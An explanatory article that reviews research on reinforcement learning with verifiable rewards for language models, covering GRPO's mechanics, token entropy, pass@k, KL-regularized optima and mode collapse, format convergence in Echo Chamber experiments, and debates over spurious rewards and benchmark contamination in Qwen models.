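# How reinforcement learning concentrates on a few tokens and amplifies patterns from pretraining

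## How reinforcement learning changes a language model's probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text, and post-training then adapts it to particular uses. For mathematics and programming, much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. For example, the recipe in *DAPO* (2025) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Studies since 2025 have found that such training leaves most of the model's word-by-word choices almost unchanged, and that many of the answers it makes common are ones the model already gave occasionally.

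### From a prompt to an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The model uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. Software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a different draw early on can lead to a quite different answer.

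Pretraining sets these probabilities by repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next in the training text becomes more probable. The resulting base model reproduces patterns in that text, including grammar, facts, ways of laying out a calculation, and common mistakes. If someone asks it the same mathematics question a thousand times, the answers vary, but they tend to fall into clusters. Some contain reasoning in prose, some contain a short program, and some give a number immediately. A cluster that holds a noticeable share of the probability is called a mode. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reinforcement learning on a language model starts from this spread of answers, whereas most earlier uses of the technique started from a blank slate.

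### One step of training

Most of the evidence comes from studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods scored answers with a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a simple checking function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. In mathematics, the function usually checks only whether the final number matches the known answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

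Training needs a way to turn these rewards into changes of probability. The most common is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model produces a group of complete answers, called rollouts. GRPO then compares each rollout's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a correct rollout of 2,000 tokens, the token that set up the right equation gets +1.73, and so do the comma after it and the tokens in any false start that the model later corrected.

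If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. *DAPO* discards these questions and keeps sampling until it fills the batch with questions that have both correct and wrong answers.

The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits. For each token GRPO maximizes

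$$\min\big(r_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the rollout, $\pi_{\text{current}}$ is the model as training has changed it since, and $o_t$ is the token. The importance ratio $r_t$ starts at 1. Once it passes $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ for a token with positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ for one with negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. This is clipping.

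Because the limit is relative to a token's probability, it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, where a token at probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. The DAPO algorithm raises the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28, which still lets the rare token rise only to 0.0128 in one round. The number of rollouts and updates in a round varies between recipes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and made a single update from each batch, so the ratio is still 1 when the update happens and clipping has no effect. DAPO samples 16 rollouts per question and makes 16 updates from each batch.

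GRPO in its original form also subtracts a KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the current model's probabilities and those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04. DAPO drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

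With the penalty in place, one can write down where perfect training would end. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard result for an answer $y$ with reward $R(y)$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is 0 or 1, this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescales the total to 1. If $\beta = 0.25$ and the reference model gets a question right 2% of the time, the factor is about 55 and the success rate rises to 53% after rescaling. Correct answers keep their proportions to one another, and an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Actual runs use only a handful of rollouts per question, often without the penalty, and may not reach this ideal.

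### Where the model is uncertain

Because GRPO spreads one advantage over a whole rollout, it would be natural to expect change everywhere in the text. But the positions in an answer differ greatly in how much room they leave for change. Token entropy measures that room:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. If three continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.03 nats. If one has 0.99 and another 0.01, it is about 0.06.

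Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. A fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the entropy of a coin toss (0.693). This high-entropy fifth, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, includes many words that start or redirect a line of reasoning, such as "however", "since" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest entropy are mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. Because entropy is a property of a position rather than a word, "since" may be nearly a toss-up in one sentence and almost certain in another.

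### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Researchers who say reinforcement learning concentrates on a few tokens may be making any of three claims, and papers often don't distinguish between them.

One claim is that a few tokens contribute most of the training signal. Each token's contribution is a gradient, a direction and size of change for the network's parameters. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that improbable tokens have far larger gradients than tokens the model was already nearly sure of. *GMTS* (2026) also connects gradient size to entropy.

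A separate claim is that the finished model's next-token distributions differ from the base model's at only a few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared these distributions for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024. More than 83% of positions were nearly unchanged after DAPO, and more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained method.

Large gradients at a few tokens do not by themselves produce this result, because every position shares the same parameters and an update from a few tokens can change the probabilities of many others. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, an update using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update using only those above 0.75 did. The Qwen team found that DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident choices,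 so the changed positions are not simply the uncertain ones.

*Sparse but Critical* tested whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy by swapping tokens between the base and trained models. The test was needed because these changes could mainly affect how the model opens an answer or formats the last line, and not whether the answer is right. When the base model wrote the text and the trained model supplied a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. When the trained model wrote the text, a similarly small number of base-model tokens brought accuracy back down to the base level.

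### Counting successes over many attempts

A handful of decisive tokens is compatible with a model that has become more reliable at what it could already do, and also with one that can do more. The usual instrument for telling these apart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A rate of 2% looks like failure on one attempt, yet it gives a pass@256 of about 99%.

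In practice nobody knows $p$, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random choice of k from those samples includes a correct one. One of their example programming problems had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which works out at a pass@100 of about 39%.

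Benchmarks average pass@k over many questions, and the ranking of two models on this average can reverse as k grows. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, the base model solves each question 2% of the time, while the trained model always solves four and never solves the other six. The trained model leads by 40% to 2% at k = 1 but trails by 40% to 99% at k = 256. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training does push tasks towards being always solved or never solved, even when the model has to use tools over several turns.

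If a gain in pass@k appears at small k but fades at large k, this suggests that the model more reliably produces answers it could already produce. A gain that persists at large k suggests that the model can solve more problems, though Matrenok and colleagues add that it does not prove the model has found a strategy outside the base model's distribution. Pass@k also counts a faulty argument as a success if it happens to reach the right number. Since April 2025, researchers have disputed how much pass@k curves can show.

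### Sharpening, and learning something new

Sharpening means moving probability onto answers that the base model already gave with some frequency. In a narrower sense, which goes back to *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), it means shifting a model towards the responses in which it is already most confident, without any outside reward. One version raises the probability of every complete answer to a power greater than one, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

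Sharpening in the two senses can move the same answer's probability in opposite directions. Suppose a base model gives only three answers to a question, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the second is correct. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the correct answer falls from 30% to 20%. A reward for correctness, with the $\beta$ of 0.25 used earlier, raises it to 96%. That is still sharpening in the broad sense, because the base model already gave the correct answer some of the time, but certainty alone would never have selected it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward in mathematics, using models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Training on the model's own certainty helped at first and then became unstable, while training on correctness gave steady gains.

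Learning something new would mean producing answers that the base model gave too rarely for ordinary sampling to find. The difference between new and existing abilities is one of degree, because a next-token distribution normally gives every token some probability. Training depends on whether a success appears among the rollouts. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about 8% of the time. In the remaining groups, all the rollouts fail, so they all have zero advantage.

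Clay and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which small Qwen models earned a reward only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of attempts before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10%, while Qwen3-8B, a larger model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%, so the all-or-nothing reward explains much of its earlier shortfall. But that model already produced the quotation about once in 200 attempts before training.

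## 2022 to 2024: why rewarding a model narrows its answers

Researchers had seen reinforcement learning narrow a model's output well before the term RLVR existed. Models trained to maximize a score for translations, summaries, stories or dialogue tended to produce less fluent and more repetitive text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argued that this narrowing follows from the objective and would happen even if training worked perfectly.

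### The optimum with and without a KL penalty

Suppose we train a model only to maximize its average reward, and training can produce any distribution over answers. If one answer scores higher than all the others, the best distribution gives it a probability of 1, since any probability on another answer lowers the average. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the best distributions give all the probability to those answers. This would still be true if the model tried more answers during training or if the reward matched human preferences exactly.

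With a KL penalty, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, as shown earlier. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. They credit the penalty with preserving the reference model's fluency and variety.

How much variety it preserves depends on the rewards and on $\beta$. For example, a base model might solve a mathematics problem by a common method in 20% of its answers and by a rare method in 2%, and get the other 78% wrong. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the probability of each method is multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. After rescaling, the common method has 90.9% of the probability and the rare one 9.1%. The 10-to-1 ratio from pretraining stays the same whatever the value of $\beta$. Now suppose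 the rare method gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, perhaps because of a small deduction for length.

| Reward (common, rare) | β | Common method | Rare method | Wrong | Ratio of common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% | 2% | 78% | 10 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.02% | 10 to 1 |
| 1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.5% | 0.02% | 27 to 1 |
| 1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 99.9995% | 0.0005% | almost 0 | 220,000 to 1 |

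GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the general rule as a ratio between any two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and $\beta$ has no effect, but a small $\beta$ magnifies any difference between them. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal answers more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. A higher reward can also make up for an answer's rarity. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.23 of reward would make the rare method as probable as the common one, because $0.1 \times \ln 10$ is 0.23. A program that gives every correct answer the same reward never provides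 this extra reward.

This part of the argument doesn't fully support the paper's title. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so they count an optimum as a failure if it keeps the base model's uneven split among correct answers. But when correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum is no more uneven among them than the base model was. The formula therefore explains why training doesn't make a rare method common, but not why training would make it rarer.

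The same $\beta$ can also mean quite different things for different models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, solves for the value that makes a share $\mu$ of the answers correct at the optimum, when the base model gets a share $p$ right:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A base model that is right 10% of the time needs a $\beta$ of 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that is right half the time needs 0.45. The values used in practice are usually much smaller. Taken at face value, the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* would put the optimum at about 99% correct even on a question the base model gets right once in a billion attempts. Training would never find such an answer by sampling, so on hard questions the optimum is a poor guide to where a run will end.

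### What human feedback did to summaries

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a continuous score from a network trained on human preferences, so two good answers rarely tie. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured RLHF's effect on LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mainly on summarizing Reddit posts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trained the model to imitate given summaries of about 120,000 posts. RLHF then started from the SFT model, with a reward network fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a $\beta$ of 0.05. A third method, best-of-16, sampled 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward.

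To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences to compare wording, used a second network to measure how similar the sentences were in meaning, and checked how often one summary contradicted or implied another. They also compared one summary from each post to see whether the model was settling into one style whatever the input.

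For a given post, the RLHF summaries were much less varied than the SFT ones in wording and meaning, though not in logic. Across posts, they were slightly less varied. Best-of-16 used the same reward network but was about as varied across posts as SFT, or more so, which suggests that the reward alone doesn't explain the loss. Models of several sizes from another family, OPT, showed the same trends. But on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short outputs. They also compared RLHF with SFT rather than with the base model, and SFT may narrow the output too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures it in next-token predictions or in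 whole outputs.

The RLHF model's outputs were less varied than the SFT model's, but they were also better. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4, in place of human judges, compare each output with a reference answer. RLHF won more of these comparisons than SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the training had not included. All the methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. In tests of instruction following, RLHF held up much better than SFT on the least familiar requests, which had several steps that build on one another.

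Kirk and colleagues then raised $\beta$ to see whether they could trade some quality for variety. Quality fell, but so did the variety of summaries for a given post. This seems to conflict with the formula, since a large enough penalty should return the SFT model, whose summaries were more varied. The runs probably did not reach the optimum, in which case variety also depends on the path training takes.

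### When every correct answer earns the same

RLVR's fixed reward removes the small differences in score. If there is also no KL penalty, as in DAPO, the objective doesn't favor one mixture of correct answers over another. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy (the model's distribution over answers) that puts all its probability on correct answers is equally optimal. The objective is the total probability of being correct, and all of these policies reach its maximum of 1. In the example, a model that always used the common method would score the same as one that split its answers evenly between the two methods.

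Sampling then determines which of these policies the model moves toward during training. GRPO gives every correct rollout for a question the same advantage, so a method's total contribution to the update depends on how often it appears. In a group of 16 rollouts, the common method appears 3.2 times on average and the rare one 0.32 times. About 72% of groups contain no example of the rare method, so those groups can reinforce only the common one.

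Lochab and colleagues show mathematically that the expected log-ratio of two correct methods' probabilities grows at each update in proportion to the difference between those probabilities, so the more likely method tends to pull further ahead. Once a method's probability falls far below one over the group size, it almost never appears among the rollouts and has little chance of recovering. They checked this in a simulation with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability. Nearly all the probability ended up on the correct output that had started ahead. When the outputs started level, chance differences in the samples determined which one won.

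The drift doesn't depend on unlucky samples. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an idealized model with a separate adjustable score for each answer and no noise. For answers $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p$ and advantages $a$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If the two advantages are equal and positive, the more probable answer's lead grows. If the common method, the rare method and the wrong answers each count as a single answer, the ratio in the example rises under this equation from 10 to 1 to about 50 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 90%. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but the advantages in this equation shrink towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so the drift slows. A run of ordinary length could stop well before only one answer is left. A real language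 model also uses the same parameters for all its answers, so reinforcing one method may raise or lower the probability of another.

GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for writing either 1 or 2 in the required format. They tried KL penalties with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.03. In all but one of the runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already wrote more often. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so training narrowed the answers more than the formula predicts. When they gave a larger reward for the less probable number, the model kept writing both in many runs.

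### Whether a penalty can prevent collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue that a KL penalty rules out collapse onto one output or a few. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to plant errors in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, using KL and entropy terms to keep the planted errors varied. They reason that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, because it multiplies each of those probabilities by an exponential, which is always positive.

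Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a theorem that appears to contradict this. The theorem covers penalties based on the KL divergence and on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of it. For any share below 100%, the best strategy holds at least that share at the optimum once its reward lead over the second best, divided by $\beta$, passes some finite threshold. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the common method reaches a 99% share once its reward is 0.23 higher than the rare one's.

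The two results are compatible because one concerns whether a probability is zero and the other concerns how large it is. In the last row of the table, the rare method still has a nonzero probability, about 1 in 220,000, but a user who sampled 256 answers would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Juneja and colleagues add that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens.

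The theorem's application is less clear when rewards are 0 or 1, since any two correct answers then earn the same reward. Huang, Xu and Li instead assign a reward to each strategy, meaning a group of answers whose probabilities training tends to raise or lower together. Suppose two strategies start out equally common, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. If training can pick out the correct answers within each strategy, the optimum has a ratio of about 9 to 8. If it can only raise or lower each strategy as a whole, the ratio depends on the full 0.1 gap in average reward, and with a $\beta$ of 0.01 it becomes about 22,000 to 1. Actual training probably falls between these cases. Huang, Xu and Li also found that GRPO runs on Qwen and Phi models suddenly lost accuracy late in training, even with one of the two penalties.

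All of these optima rest on the assumption that the model can represent any distribution over answers. Dymetman shows that if it can, lowering $\beta$ under a 0-or-1 reward brings the optimum ever closer to the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. To see what happens when it can't, Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. But the model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can't look back at the first.

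At a $\beta$ of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered base model would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that aren't one token repeated. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes training towards the filtered model directly. In this toy case, though, the version that covers the filtered model best, by one standard measure, produces a correct sequence only 39% of the time.

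Dymetman attributes the collapse to what the tiny model can't represent. That explains the fall from nine sequences to three, because a model of this kind that is always correct can pair each middle token with only one last token, but it doesn't explain the fall from three to one. A policy that divides the probability among 000, 111 and 222 is also perfectly accurate and can stay closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the objective than one that produces only 000. The final collapse must come from the training process. When $\beta$ is small, all the fully correct policies have almost the same score, so there is little to move the model away from whichever one it reaches first.

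## From April 2025: which pretraining pattern the training amplifies

The theory predicts that reinforcement learning will concentrate a model's answers on a few of the patterns it learned in pretraining. To find out which ones, researchers need to know what was in the pretraining data, and the developers of most open models don't publish this. For example, many of the experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch on open datasets whose formats they could recognize in the models' answers.

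### Three formats, one survivor

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. They learned from mathematical documents and code, plus up to three sets of worked problems. In one set, TinyGSM, every solution is a Python function, and all the functions share one name. Solutions in OpenMathInstruct1 also contain code, but between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in prose. A text search can therefore identify which set a model's answer resembles.

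Zhao and colleagues did most of the reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO compares a rollout's reward with a second network's estimate rather than with the rewards of other rollouts. They took the questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers.

One 150M model's pretraining data included all three sets. Within the first epoch, or pass through the training questions, the model came to answer almost entirely in the TinyGSM format, and its accuracy rose most in that period. By the end of training, majority@64, the share of questions on which the most frequent of 64 sampled answers is correct, had risen by about 5%. Pass@64, the share on which at least one of the 64 is correct, fell slightly late in training. The model had therefore become more consistent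 but no longer solved some questions it used to solve occasionally.

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the prose answers. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and pass@64 stayed level. Removing the KL penalty made little difference compared with 0.001.

GRPO led to the same convergence, but less smoothly. In one run, the answers were moving towards prose when they suddenly switched to TinyGSM code, and accuracy dropped before recovering. The larger KL coefficient didn't preserve the other formats under GRPO, perhaps because the software put the KL penalty into the loss for GRPO and into the reward for PPO.

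A third method, expert iteration, shifted the formats only mildly. It samples 64 answers to each question, discards the wrong ones and the duplicates, and fine-tunes the base model on the rest. The resulting model generates the answers for the next round, but each round fine-tunes the original base model again. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this restart slows the shift, since changes to the parameters can't build up across rounds. The restart may also have reduced accuracy. A 150M model pretrained on eight repetitions of TinyGSM scored less than 45% on GSM8K after three rounds of expert iteration, compared with almost 60% after PPO.

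### What decides the winner

In the idealized equation of Sinha and colleagues, how much an answer gains on other answers depends on its probability multiplied by its advantage. If training can only raise or lower the probability of each format as a whole, a format that is right more often than average has a positive advantage, and one that is right less often has a negative one. The more accurate of two formats should therefore become the more common one, even if it starts out rarer.

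Most of the 150M runs fit this prediction, but some of the others don't.

| Model | Worked problems in pretraining | Format after training | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM and 4 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No (28% against 62%) | Yes |
| 150M | TinyGSM and 8 passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
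| 1B | All three sets | Prose | No | No |

The two 150M models in the table started with a similar mix of formats, but the one with eight passes converged on the less accurate format. It finished with lower accuracy than the other model and got worse near the end of training. With GRPO, it converged on the same format, and its accuracy collapsed and didn't recover. One possible reason is that OpenMathInstruct1 draws on the GSM8K training questions, which the reinforcement learning also uses. After eight passes, the model may have been more accurate in that format on the training questions than on the test questions. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues give accuracy by format only for the test questions.

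The 1B model's shift to prose is harder to explain by memorization, because prose was initially its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM code. Zhao and colleagues attribute the shift to the larger model's greater capacity to solve problems in prose. If so, which format dominates depends partly on how much each can improve during training, which initial accuracy doesn't measure. All the formats in these runs came from pretraining, but neither their initial frequency nor their initial accuracy was enough to predict which would dominate.

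It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond formats. A model settles on Python or prose within the first few tokens, but it can change its line of reasoning at many points in an answer. Two different arguments in prose would count as the same format here, and only later experiments on synthetic tasks track the selection of reasoning strategies. The models were also small, and their pretraining data was almost all mathematical, with at most three sharply distinct styles of worked solution. Data from the whole web contains many more styles, and they overlap.

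### Gains beyond the choice of format

Training also helped when Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, which left it only one format to use. PPO raised the model's accuracy and made its answers more typical of TinyGSM. The model more often copied the question into the function's description, left out comments, and settled on one kind of quotation mark. The quotation marks can hardly affect the arithmetic, so training seems to have reinforced details that merely accompanied correct answers, as one would expect when every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

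Reinforcement learning was more effective when the model had seen more of TinyGSM, the dataset whose pattern it came to amplify, during pretraining. Among 150M-parameter models that had seen TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times, the one that had seen it eight times gained the most and finished highest. Majority@64 rose by 5–10% during these runs, but pass@64 didn't improve.

The results on harder problems are less consistent with pure narrowing. After PPO on GSM8K, the 1B model with all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A switch away from TinyGSM functions, which suit school arithmetic better than competition mathematics, may explain part of the gain but not all of it, because a 1B model whose worked problems were all in prose gained about as much, from 34.6% to 44.4%. When Zhao and colleagues trained on questions from MATH itself, with the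 same settings, the gains on MATH-500 were smaller.

On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, pass@64 rose from 25% to 38% for the model with all three sets and from 27% to 37% for the prose-only one. Zhao and colleagues caution that AIME questions from before 2022 may overlap with MATH, and the OpenMathInstruct sets include problems derived from MATH. The 90 questions from 2022 to 2024 should overlap less, but the models solved at most two or three of them on a single attempt. Pass@64 on these questions also rose, but the figures are hard to rely on because the paper gives 0% for one base model in one table and 10% in another.

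### Random rewards

In these experiments the reward depended on whether an answer was correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points using rewards for correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised accuracy, and Shao and colleagues reported gains of 15–20 points or more across their faulty rewards. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from such rewards.

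Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes already likely behavior more likely over many updates, even when rewards are random. Without clipping, random rewards shouldn't push the model in any particular direction, because each answer's advantage is zero on average. With clipping, once a token's probability rises past the upper limit for an update, only negative advantages still count, so the net push is downward. Below the lower limit, the net push is upward. A token that is already very likely never reaches the upper limit, so it can only get the upward push.

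One such behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing out a solution as Python code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90% under the faulty rewards. These models' code answers are correct more often than their other answers, so *Spurious Rewards* attributes part of the higher score to more frequent use of code and not to any new skill.

Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to cope with a starting prompt that lowered its score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardized evaluations.

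### Memorized answers

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings word for word.

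Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved performance steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results, with at most small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, meaning test questions in the pretraining data, rather than from Qwen's mathematical strength.

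The audit is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive because its problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new. Wu and colleagues explain the failure there partly by the model's lower confidence. They give a typical token probability of about 0.5 for the ten-step problems, which is too low for the upward bias from clipping to apply. By that reasoning, random rewards could also strengthen a correct answer that the model is confident in because of skill rather than memorization. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only restored the accuracy it already had without the official chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks a text as a conversation.

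Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo models assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time. Accuracy recovered when they copied a layer up to the 20th but dropped sharply at the 21st. Llama showed no comparable recovery. They interpret layers 18 to 20 as where the model triggers retrieval of a stored answer, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons there.

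This evidence supports the view that memorization is one thing training amplifies. However, Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include questions it now gets right because its answers are better formatted. On LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of leakage, accuracy still improved slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that better formatting or existing abilities explain those gains.

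### Random rewards on other models

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) challenged both the clipping explanation and the contamination one. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That comparison alone isn't conclusive, because the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while a small bias can build up. But the model often still improved with clipping off, and sometimes got worse with it on. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so the model can improve on random rewards without becoming more certain.

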